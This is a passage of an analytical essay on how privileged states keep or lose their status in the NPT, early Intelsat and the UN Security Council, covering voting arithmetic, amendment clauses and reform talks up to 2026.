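The cut-off of 1 January 1967 fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by hurrying a test. The cut-off also covered France and China, which had not helped to write the treaty. They stayed out until 1992, but were then able to join as nuclear-weapon states and keep their weapons.

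A government can seek a designated seat at the IAEA by building reactors and trying to win over the Board, but it has no way to become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because amending the treaty's cutoff date would need the consent of all five states that already have that status. The fixed date at least applies equally to everyone, so nobody can use the NPT's definition to reward a friend or punish an enemy, whereas the Board could drop South Africa over apartheid.

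### India's objection

India took part in the NPT negotiations but refused to sign the treaty. It had wanted balanced obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states, a principle the UN General Assembly had endorsed in 1965. The treaty instead barred new nuclear powers while allowing the existing ones to keep building weapons. India called it discriminatory and has held that position since.

India's security concerns strengthened its objection. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. The treaty would have recognised China's weapons and required India to renounce its own. India also objected to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions by non-nuclear-weapon states, and it described its 1974 test as peaceful. It tested weapons openly in 1998. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual requirement that a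 buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. This gave India access to much of the trade that the NPT promises its members, but not the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state.

### The case for a fixed date

Supporters of the NPT can argue that the treaty works because its cut-off date is unfair. If the treaty had defined a nuclear-weapon state as any state that had exploded a device, with no cut-off, any member could have gained the right to keep nuclear weapons by testing one. India, Pakistan and North Korea would all have qualified. The IAEA can use a moving criterion because a country that becomes more advanced in civilian technology does not harm other members.

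The non-nuclear-weapon states also gain from the cutoff date. A government that gives up the bomb mainly wants its neighbours to do the same, and it benefits from their promise whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states deserve their position. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals that both had nuclear programmes, joined the treaty in the 1990s. If the treaty had allowed new nuclear-weapon states, each country would have had a reason to watch for the other's first test.

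In 1968 there was no prospect of the five giving up their weapons, so the realistic choice was between a treaty with two classes of members and no treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, the only class open to them.

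The treaty is not the only reason for this. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and export controls made bombs harder to build. North Korea joined the treaty, developed its programme and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, the argument against opening the privileged group to new testers is very strong. It is a much weaker argument for letting the five keep their weapons indefinitely. The treaty could keep the list closed and still set a deadline for disarmament, but it sets none.

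### From 1995 to 2026

Article X of the treaty provided for a conference 25 years after it took effect, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Some non-aligned states wanted fixed, renewable periods, which would have let them ask at each renewal what the nuclear-weapon states had done about disarmament.

The 1995 conference in New York extended the NPT indefinitely without a vote. In return, the parties agreed to strengthen the review conferences held every five years and adopted a set of disarmament principles that called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Governments concluded that treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The parties also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The non-nuclear-weapon states had good reason to want their neighbours'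 promises to be permanent, but by agreeing to the extension they gave up their strongest leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states.

In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members and recognises no privileged class. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind them, and the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states remains.

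On 22 May, the 2026 review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

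Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, since those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all broke down over one. A nuclear-weapon state was also party to each dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle East zone promised in 1995, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The conferences work by consensus, so Iran could block the 2026 document as easily as the United States could. But a failed conference does not suspend or shorten the treaty, so the five nuclear-weapon states keep their status.

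## How did the United States control early Intelsat, and how did it lose control?

The members of Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, used their chance to renegotiate its terms, whereas the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up theirs in 1995. Between 1969 and 1971, Intelsat's members negotiated permanent rules that ended the American majority and veto, and scheduled an American company's management of the satellites to end in 1979.

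### Why Washington chose a consortium

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history written to support a proposal about advanced AI, reports that Vice President Lyndon Johnson replied by recommending a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The United States trailed in the space race overall but led in communications satellites, and a system that reached poor countries would also give it influence there.

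The telephone company AT&T told American regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build a satellite system itself. It carried almost all international calls from the United States, most of them to Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The State Department did not want a private monopoly negotiating with foreign governments on a matter of national prestige.

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it US policy to build the satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries". It provided for a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States. Telephone and telegraph carriers could hold half of its shares and the public the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Several senators filibustered the bill for weeks. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation to the Intelsat talks, recalled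 in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the senators argued the United States should own the satellites and lease circuits to everyone else because it had developed the technology.

The senators lost, but the Act did not specify what form the international body would take. For about a year, William Gilbert Carter was the only State Department official working full-time on space communications. He said in Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that "there really was no plan at all."

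The United States could have paid for the satellites alone. COMSAT's first sale of shares, in 1964, raised 200 million dollars, the estimated cost of the whole system. Carter described the sum as partly a negotiating ploy, since COMSAT could tell the British that it didn't need their money. Some officials wanted to build the system first and let other countries use it afterwards.

But a satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries the government department that ran the telephones would decide whether to build one. Governments also had to agree on radio frequencies for satellites through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where every state has one vote. The United States therefore needed other countries' consent, though not their money or technology. It also wanted political credit for sharing the system, which it was unlikely to earn by imposing it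 on them.

### A few allies, outside the UN

Some State Department officials wanted a UN-style forum with equal votes, but Carter and his colleagues expected it to turn into a "debating society". They chose the governments whose telephone traffic would make the system pay, first Western Europe and Canada, then Australia and Japan. According to Forethought, Washington also wanted Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans. Washington expected developing countries to insist on equal votes and feared that the Soviet Union would use UN talks to cause delay.

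American officials talked to the Soviet Union only after their talks with the Europeans were well advanced. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, suggested meeting in June 1964, when "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal", according to *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department volume of official papers. At Geneva that month, the Soviet delegation asked why the Americans based their majority on telephone traffic and gave so little weight to television. It also objected that the consortium could set the terms for any country that joined after the first six months.

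COMSAT would have preferred to negotiate with the Europeans one at a time. But twenty-two European governments had formed a conference on satellite communications, and in March 1964 its spokesman said they were "determined to negotiate in common". Europe had no rocket that could launch a communications satellite, so it could not threaten to build a rival system. Negotiating together did at least keep COMSAT from playing one government off against another.

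According to an American position paper of February 1964, American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. The Europeans would probably demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

The Americans proposed calling the rules "interim", which appealed to European governments that feared what Carter called "perpetual domination by US technology". Those governments expected to have better technology, and so a stronger position, by the second negotiation. Washington made this concession because it wanted a quick agreement. Carter thought COMSAT also hoped to keep a leading role by doing a good job. Eleven governments signed on 20 August 1964.

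### The voting arithmetic

Each member's quota set both its share of the costs and its votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which governed the system. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The interim rules had no procedure for updating the quotas as traffic changed, so they continued to reflect the 1964 estimates.

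When new members joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the rules limited the combined original quotas of all newcomers to 17 percent. The table applies that limit to the quotas in the annex to the 1964 agreement, as printed by the UK Foreign Office.

| | Votes in 1964 | Votes once newcomers held 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe (15 members) | 30.5 | 25.3 |
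| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States would keep 83 percent of its original 61 percent share, or 50.63 percent. The annex lists the United States at 61.0 percent, and its nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100. The 1965 note *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* gives the same list. Forethought instead gives a starting share of 60.1 percent and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent, but these figures are inconsistent, because 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.88.

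The discrepancy matters because the committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast. With 50.6 percent, the United States could pass or block any ordinary decision alone, but with 49.9 percent, all the other members voting together could have outvoted it. Its share could fall further only if it declined to pay its part of any extra capital and other members paid instead.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a majority, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users, new members' quotas and COMSAT's pay as manager. Such a decision needed as many votes as the largest member had, plus 12.5. In 1964 that meant 73.5 votes, and all the other members together had 39. This gave the United States a veto, although the clause did not name the country. Even a quorum required the largest member's votes plus 8.5, so the committee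 could not meet without the Americans.

The United States in turn needed 12.5 votes from the other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it also needed some European support, though any one of Britain, France or West Germany would have been enough. The Europeans could block a decision if they all voted together.

But if the committee had not agreed within sixty days on a decision needed to get the first satellites into service, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5, exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. A united Western Europe could therefore delay the choice of satellite by two months but not prevent it.

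Newcomers weakened the Europeans further. Once the newcomers held their full 17 percent, they and the three non-European allies would have about 24 votes, so with their support the United States could win any of the fourteen kinds of decision without a European vote. Forethought's statement that important decisions needed some European support was true in 1964 but would have become false as the newcomers' share grew.

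COMSAT managed the system and also cast the American votes, so it held a majority on the committee that supervised it. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously. That is weak evidence of equal influence, since members who can predict the result of a vote have little reason to insist on one.

### What control yielded

The most important early decision was which orbit to use. A geostationary satellite, about 22,300 miles up, circles as fast as the Earth turns, so it stays above the same spot, and three of them can cover nearly the whole planet. AT&T wanted satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky. Carter estimated that such a system would need fifteen or sixteen satellites, and that each ground station would need two or three antennas to follow them. Developing countries had too little traffic to justify the cost.

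AT&T argued that the distance to a geostationary satellite would delay voices too much for telephone calls, and many European telephone administrations agreed. Carter thought the administrations also wanted to keep the revenue and information they got from calls between Europe's former colonies and the north, which passed through London and Paris.

At an ITU conference in Geneva in 1963, American officials set up a telephone link to the United Nations in New York through Syncom, an experimental geostationary satellite, and invited delegates to call their ambassadors. The calls were perfectly clear. Carter, a participant, believed two decades later that this demonstration had decided the choice of orbit. The formal choice for the global system was still open in 1964, but the interim agreement specified geostationary orbit for the first satellites. Early Bird, built by the American firm Hughes,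 was launched in April 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969, about two years later than planned.

Forethought also credits the Defense Department with pushing for geostationary satellites, but documents from 1964 suggest the opposite. Congressman Chet Holifield told President Johnson that the department had planned a medium-altitude system and that a geostationary one would not meet its specifications. Leonard Jaffe, who ran NASA's communications satellite programme, told the COMSAT History Project that the department had come to doubt geostationary orbit after its own project failed. The aim of reaching poor countries explains the choice of geostationary orbit better than military need does.

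The allies' objections mattered even before they had any votes. In early 1964 the Defense Department hoped to use about half of the system's capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system, and the European conference called the idea a "political non-starter". The United States later set up separate satellites for defence.

Control also brought work to American industry. The agreement required COMSAT to buy the best equipment at the best price. COMSAT had to spread contracts among members only when bids were comparable, and then in rough proportion to their quotas, which again favoured American firms. COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before the agreement, and the rules exempted such contracts from competitive bidding but made the other members share the cost. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only in equipment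 for Intelsat's system.

The American monopoly on launches protected Intelsat from rivals. Rostow's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), a White House directive, allowed the United States to refuse launches, rocket parts, detailed drawings and manufacturing methods for any foreign communications satellite inconsistent with a single global system. Officials could investigate the intended use themselves instead of accepting the applicant's account.

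### The clause that reopened the rules

Article IX of the interim agreement forced the renegotiation by requiring a report on new rules and then a conference. The report had to consider a permanent organisation with a general conference and an international staff. Whatever form the new rules took, they had to let every ITU member join and give all parties a chance to help determine general policy. The members were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970.

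But Article IX did not oblige the United States to accept any particular result. Article XV kept the interim rules in force until permanent ones replaced them, however long that took, so the United States could have kept its majority by letting the talks drag on. The permanent rules took effect more than three years late.

The Europeans needed leverage as well as a conference, and by 1970 they had more of it than in 1964. They were developing their own rocket and planning regional satellites, and President Nixon wanted them to help pay for the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* (1971), U. Alexis Johnson told COMSAT's president that European governments would find it easier to join the new programme if they gave up their rocket and spent the money there. They would do that only if the United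 States promised to launch their satellites. A flat American refusal to allow regional systems would have given Europe a strong reason to finish the rocket.

Membership had also grown, from nineteen founders to 69 by the start of the conference and 79 by its end. The United States had encouraged this growth through the White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service*, which directed agencies to persuade selected poor countries to build ground stations. The new members took small quotas but wanted an international organisation, and Washburn thought this was why the talks took so long. At the final session, changing any unresolved part of the text required a two-thirds majority, so the United States needed the support of many other governments.

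### The bargain of 1969–71

The United States set out its position in October 1967. It wanted a governing body of about eighteen members, much like the existing committee, and an annual assembly "generally of low key importance", according to the American position paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. COMSAT would continue as manager, at least for the time being.

Most other members wanted Intelsat to have its own staff and to take over from COMSAT quickly. The Europeans also wanted the right to launch regional satellites. France, which Washburn remembered as the most difficult delegation, was interested in a satellite that would link it with French-speaking Quebec. Developing countries wanted more say over policy and contracts.

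The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Leonard Marks, who led the American delegation, expected one session to be enough, but the negotiations lasted 27 months. A committee spent the rest of 1969 reducing the number of rival proposals. At the second session, in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise package, and a working group turned it into a draft. Delegates settled the remaining disputes with a smaller package in the spring of 1971 and agreed on the text that May.

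| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below 50.6% | No more than 40%, whatever its share of ownership |
| Manager | COMSAT, with no end date | COMSAT under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Body of all member states | None | Assembly of Parties, with one vote per state |
| Regional satellites | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

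The 40 percent cap alone would not have ended the American veto, since 40 percent is enough to block a decision that needs two thirds of the votes. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) therefore also let the new Board of Governors pass important decisions with the approval of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes the approving governors held. The United States could then block a decision only if at least three other governors joined it.

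COMSAT kept much of its work. Intelsat's own staff would be in charge after 1979, but they had to contract out operations "to the maximum extent practicable". Washburn said it was hard to get the others to accept that phrase. He thought COMSAT's chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. Others in the company thought the change was inevitable and expected American use of the satellites to grow more slowly than everyone else's. Under the new rules a member's share of ownership followed its use, so the American share would have fallen in any case.

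Article XIV(d) set out the compromise on regional satellites. A group of countries planning a regional system had to submit it to Intelsat, whose Assembly would judge whether it was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". After long argument over penalties, the delegates agreed that these findings would only be recommendations.

The United States could still enforce the Assembly's recommendations. U. Alexis Johnson's letter proposed that Washington commit in advance to launching a regional satellite only if two thirds of the Assembly approved it. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority for a project that the United States opposed as harmful. An unfavourable recommendation could therefore stop any country that depended on an American rocket. Europe's Ariane rocket eventually ended that dependence, and in October 1983 it launched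 one of Intelsat's own satellites.

### Competition and privatisation

The Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat lost more business to its own members, which set up domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, including Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat.

By 1985, Intelsat had 110 members, and American regulators had just approved private satellite companies that would compete with it. The companies' plans had to go through the Article XIV(d) procedure, but Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if the Assembly found against them, because the article contained no sanctions. The United States had entered the 1969 talks opposed to any system but Intelsat, and the weak clause it accepted as a compromise now left room for American companies.

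Washburn expected fibre-optic cables to do Intelsat more damage than private satellites, and in the 1990s cables did take over most of its telephone traffic between major points. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to charge poor countries the same low prices. Rich members lost interest in supporting it. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill in developing countries.

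The member governments privatised Intelsat in 2001. They kept a small treaty organisation to protect public access to satellite services, and it now has 149 member states. The satellites now belong to SES, a company based in Luxembourg.

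## Why can the other members not vote the privileges away?

Governments that want to remove a privilege usually have to amend the founding treaty, under rules that the founders also wrote. Intelsat was an exception. Its interim rules obliged members to hold a conference, where they ended the American majority.

Three obstacles can stop the other members from voting the privileges away. One state may hold a veto over amendments. Even if no state has a veto, an amendment may need more ratifications than its supporters can collect. Reformers may also disagree about what should replace the privilege, in which case nobody puts a proposal to the vote. All three obstacles apply to the Security Council, but no permanent member has ever had to block an adopted amendment by refusing to ratify it.

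### The amendment clauses

| Treaty | Vote needed to adopt a change | Ratifications needed | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two thirds of all Assembly members (129 of 193) | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | Each permanent member |
| UN Charter, Article 109 (review conference) | To call the conference: two thirds of all Assembly members and any nine Council members. To adopt its results: two thirds of the conference | Same as Article 108 | Nobody can block the conference; each permanent member can block its results |
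| IMF, Article XXVIII | Approval by the Board of Governors | Three fifths of members with 85% of the votes; every member for three protected clauses | The United States; any member on the protected clauses |
| World Bank, Article VIII | Approval by the Board of Governors | Same as the IMF, with a different list of protected clauses | The United States; any member on the protected clauses |
| NPT, Article VIII | Majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA Board | The same combination | Each nuclear-weapon state and each party on the IAEA Board |
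| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two thirds of those voting in the General Conference | Two thirds of all members | Nobody |
| Intelsat, 1971 agreement, Article XVII | Approval by the Assembly of Parties | Two thirds of states holding two thirds of the shares, or 85% of states whatever their shares | Nobody |

The permanent members can veto a Charter amendment only at ratification, but other states can block it earlier, in the General Assembly. Article 108 requires two thirds of all members, not just of those voting, to approve an amendment, so sixty-five states can defeat one by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

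An amendment in the Fund or the Bank needs the support of enough member states as well as enough votes. In the Fund, 77 of the 191 members can block an amendment by not accepting it, even if they hold very few votes.

Some clauses have even stronger protection. Under the IMF's Articles, every member must accept any amendment to the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* give the same protection to shareholders' pre-emptive right to buy new shares. These two rules make votes hard to move, and even the smallest member can block a change to either. Japan and the European countries that stand to lose votes therefore have a legal guarantee that doesn't depend on the American veto and that the United States could not abolish without their consent.

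The NPT's amendment clause, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lets the largest number of states block a change. A third of the parties can demand a conference to consider an amendment. To pass, it needs a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal was circulated. The same states must then ratify it. The Board has 35 members, nearly all of them parties to the treaty, so about thirty non-nuclear states also hold a veto.

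A designated seat on the IAEA Board gives an NPT party a veto over amendments to the treaty, though it carries no veto inside the agency. Canada, Japan, Australia and South Africa hold that veto almost permanently, while most other parties hold it only when they are elected to the Board. India also has a designated seat but has no veto over the treaty because it never joined. The amendment rule protects non-nuclear states too, since the five nuclear-weapon states cannot rewrite the promise of peaceful nuclear technology without them. The parties have never amended the treaty, and any amendment would bind only the states that ratified it.

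No single state can block an amendment to the IAEA Statute. A member that dislikes an amendment can leave the agency, but it cannot stay under the old rules. The high threshold for amendments has still been enough of an obstacle. Members adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board in 1999, but too few have accepted it for it to enter into force.

Intelsat treated large shareholders differently. Under its amendment clause, reproduced on the Japanese space agency's page *Article XVII*, an amendment could take effect with the approval of two thirds of the states, provided they held two thirds of the investment shares. A member with more than a third of the shares, as the United States had at the start, could block an amendment by that route, but approval by 85 percent of the states was enough regardless of shares. With 80 members, that meant 68 states, so a large shareholder needed a dozen allies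 to stop a change. An amendment bound all members once it took effect, including those that had not accepted it, but it lapsed if it had not taken effect within eighteen months. Under that rule, the IAEA's enlargement would have expired in 2001.

### The enlargement of 1963–65

The members of the United Nations have enlarged the Security Council once, through the amendment of December 1963 that added four elected seats. Sharei, who campaigns for Charter review, reports in *Reviving Article 109* that France and the Soviet Union voted against it in the Assembly, Britain and the United States abstained, and only China, then represented by the government in Taipei, voted in favour. All five had nonetheless ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965.

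Sharei attributes the reversal to pressure on the permanent members during ratification. The UN had more than doubled in size since 1945, mainly because colonies had become independent, and a government that refused to ratify would have stood alone against almost the whole membership. The decision also moved from diplomats in New York to national capitals. President Johnson cited the growth in membership when he asked the Senate for its consent, which it gave by 71 votes to 0.

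Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, also supports a review but is more cautious, arguing that it is harder to persuade powerful states to give up a privilege than to share a table.

Ryan's reading fits the rest of the record. The Assembly has adopted amendments three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971, and all of them took effect. They enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and adjusted the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference. They reduced the permanent members' share of the seats but took nothing else from them. The 1963 case shows that a permanent member's vote in the Assembly is a poor guide to whether it will ratify. We can infer little from it about how the same governments would treat a limit on the veto, because they have never been asked to ratify one.

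### Changes that needed no amendment

Members have changed how the Council works in several other ways without touching the text of the Charter.

The Council does not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. This practice dates from April 1946, when the Soviet delegate abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain and the Council treated it as adopted. In March 2011 the Council authorised force in Libya while China and Russia abstained, and on a literal reading of Article 27 that resolution would have failed. In December 1973 the Council passed a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without a single permanent member voting for it. This was possible because the Council had been enlarged to include ten elected members, who could supply the nine votes needed. The permanent members gave up nothing by accepting the practice, because any of them can still vote no.

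On 25 October 1971 the Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taipei to the government in Beijing, which it recognised as the only lawful representative of China by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. The United States had tried to have the question classed as one that needed a two-thirds majority, but lost that vote by 59 to 55. The members did not need to amend the Charter because they treated the matter as a choice between two governments that both claimed to represent China, not as a choice of which state should have the seat. The government in Taipei could not block the decision because no member has a veto in the Assembly.

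Russia took over the Soviet seat without a vote. On 24 December 1991 President Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, with the support of the other states in the new Commonwealth of Independent States. No member formally objected. Russia had only about half the Soviet Union's population, so this would have been a natural time to ask whether it should have the seat. Asking might have led to questions about the British and French seats, which may be why no permanent member did.

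The Assembly also found a way to act when the Council could not. The Soviet delegate returned to the Council in August 1950 and used the veto to stop further action on Korea. That November, on an American initiative, the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution. If a veto prevents the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force after an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council or a majority of UN members can call the meeting. The Council's call is a procedural vote, so the state that cast the veto cannot stop it.

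In 1956, Britain and France vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis, but the Security Council sent the matter to the General Assembly over their opposition. The Council did the same in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Days later, the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly, which can only make recommendations, could not force it to.

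In April 2022 the Assembly added a milder rule proposed by Liechtenstein. Ryan notes that whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must debate the matter within ten working days. The permanent member is expected to explain its veto, but the Assembly cannot overturn it.

France and Mexico have asked the permanent members to go further and voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Sharei reports that 118 states backed the idea by May 2026, but France is the only permanent member to commit to it. A state could break such a promise without violating the Charter.

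### The review conference that never met

The small states lost the argument over the veto in 1945, but they won a clause on reviewing the Charter. Campaigners call this clause the San Francisco promise. In Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, the advocate Justin Haner says delegates accepted the Charter on condition that a review conference would meet within ten years. He quotes John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, who acknowledged that acceptance had depended on "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience."

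Article 109 guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then approve it. At any other time, approval takes two thirds of the Assembly and, today, nine members of the Council.

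The Assembly held that vote on 21 November 1955 and decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Council agreed on 16 December, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. Sharei takes this as proof that the veto does not apply to calling a conference. The text supports that reading, since it requires the votes of "any" seven or nine members and does not mention the permanent ones. The ten elected members could provide nine votes alone, but if all five permanent members withheld their votes, two elected members could block the conference by doing the same.

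The Assembly then created a committee of all its members to settle a date and a place. It renewed the committee six times between 1957 and 1965, but the committee did not settle on a date. In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee "in being" without giving it a deadline to report.

No permanent member had to use its veto to stop the review conference. Governments knew that the Soviet Union could refuse to ratify whatever a conference proposed, which made holding one look pointless. The new African and Asian members, who had most to gain from a review, also obtained more seats through Article 108 while the committee still existed. These facts probably weakened the case for a conference, but they do not fully explain why so many governments voted for one and then let it drop.

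Sharei argues that the 1955 decision is still legally valid and that members only have to act on it. That might not make a conference much easier to call. The easier terms applied to the proposal on the 1955 agenda, while the general rule in Article 109 requires the votes of two thirds of the Assembly and nine members of the Council to fix the date and place. A government that opposed the conference would certainly insist on those numbers.

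### The talks on a larger Council

Since 2009 the Assembly has discussed enlargement in what it calls the intergovernmental negotiations. The first difficulty is the lack of a negotiating text. Delegations state their positions each year but do not work through a common draft line by line, as diplomats normally do when they write a treaty. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly again passed the talks on to its next session. India's ambassador compares them to a soul that has been through seventeen cycles of birth and death with "no liberation in sight", according to Prokerala's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), a report from an Indian news agency.

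The main positions differ on who should get a seat and whether that seat should carry a veto. Most of the positions below come from *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*, a United Nations summary of the Assembly's 2025 debate.

| State or group | Seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | New permanent seats, including for themselves | India objects to permanent seats without one |
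| African Group | At least two permanent seats and five more elected seats for Africa | The new permanent members should have it for as long as it exists |
| Arab Group | Permanent Arab representation | Complains that most recent vetoes concerned the Middle East |
| Uniting for Consensus (led by Italy; includes Pakistan) | More elected seats, no new permanent members | No new vetoes; at least a limit in cases of mass atrocity |
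| Russia | More seats for Asia, Latin America and Africa in a Council that stays compact | The five must lose none of their rights |
| China | Priority for Africa; interested in rotating regional seats | Must form part of a single package |
| France | An enlarged Council | Voluntary restraint in cases of mass atrocity |
| United Kingdom | Priority for Africa | Keeps its own |
| United States (September 2024) | Two permanent seats for Africa | None for the new members |

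The American entry is the position of the Biden administration, which also favoured an elected seat for small island states. African leaders demanded permanent seats again at the Assembly in September 2026, as ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported.

An amendment needs 129 votes, which these groups cannot easily assemble. The African Group has 54 members, and if all of them withhold their support, only eleven other states need to do the same to defeat a plan. Any plan by the Group of Four therefore has to satisfy the African Group, which wants the veto for Africa's new permanent members. But many of the other states whose votes are needed want fewer vetoes, and the current permanent members have no reason to create more.

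The Group of Four faced this problem in 2005, when it drafted a resolution to enlarge the Council from 15 members to 25. Six of the new seats would be permanent, but their holders would not use the veto for at least fifteen years. The African Union's own plan included the veto from the start, and Uniting for Consensus proposed ten new elected seats and no permanent ones. None of the three drafts came to a vote. India now takes a harder line than the Group of Four did in 2005. It told the Assembly in October 2026 that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class", according to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026).

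Rivalry explains part of the opposition. Italy would lose standing if Germany had a permanent seat, and Pakistan has an obvious interest in keeping India out. But Uniting for Consensus also argues, with support from the Charter's history, that a permanent seat is almost impossible to take back. Article 108 requires ratification by "all the permanent members", so unless the same amendment altered that phrase, each new permanent member would gain a veto over future amendments, even if it had no veto over the Council's ordinary decisions. Adding six permanent members would entrench eleven states instead of five. Elected members, by contrast, have to persuade the rest of the UN to choose them, as Costa Rica's delegate pointed out in the 2025 debate.

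Supporters of new permanent seats reasonably argue that elected members have to leave by the time they have learned how the Council works. The Council has spent most of its time on Africa, yet no African state has a permanent seat. More elected seats would let African states serve more often, but the same five states would remain the only permanent members.

The Indian agency's report blames Uniting for Consensus, a group of 13 states, for using procedure to block a negotiating text. The group can do this because the talks proceed by consensus, which requires much broader agreement than Article 108 of the Charter does. Under Article 108, a two-thirds majority could outvote the 13.

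China has defended that bar. Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) quotes a Chinese envoy who called the talks "the only legitimate platform" and asked members to keep to consensus. In October 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed moving to a negotiating text, setting deadlines or settling any part of the reform before the rest, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He said the purpose of reform was to end the over-representation of developed countries, an aim that would count against Germany and Japan. Without a text, China never has to vote on an African seat, so it can hold this position and still call itself a friend of African reform.

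As the session ended in 2026, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's outgoing president, said that several options for reform were under discussion for the first time (Louis, 2026, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*). She also admitted that agreement by the five permanent members was "not really realistic". India and others pointed out that a list of options was still not a draft.

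The permanent members' veto over Charter amendments matters even though none of them has used it, because governments see little point in making painful concessions to each other over a text that any one of the five can block by not ratifying it. The five have not needed the veto because the aspirants and their rivals cannot produce 129 votes for a single plan. As long as that continues, Russia and China face no consequences for opposing reform, and France and Britain can support it without finding out what they would lose.

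### The campaign for Article 109

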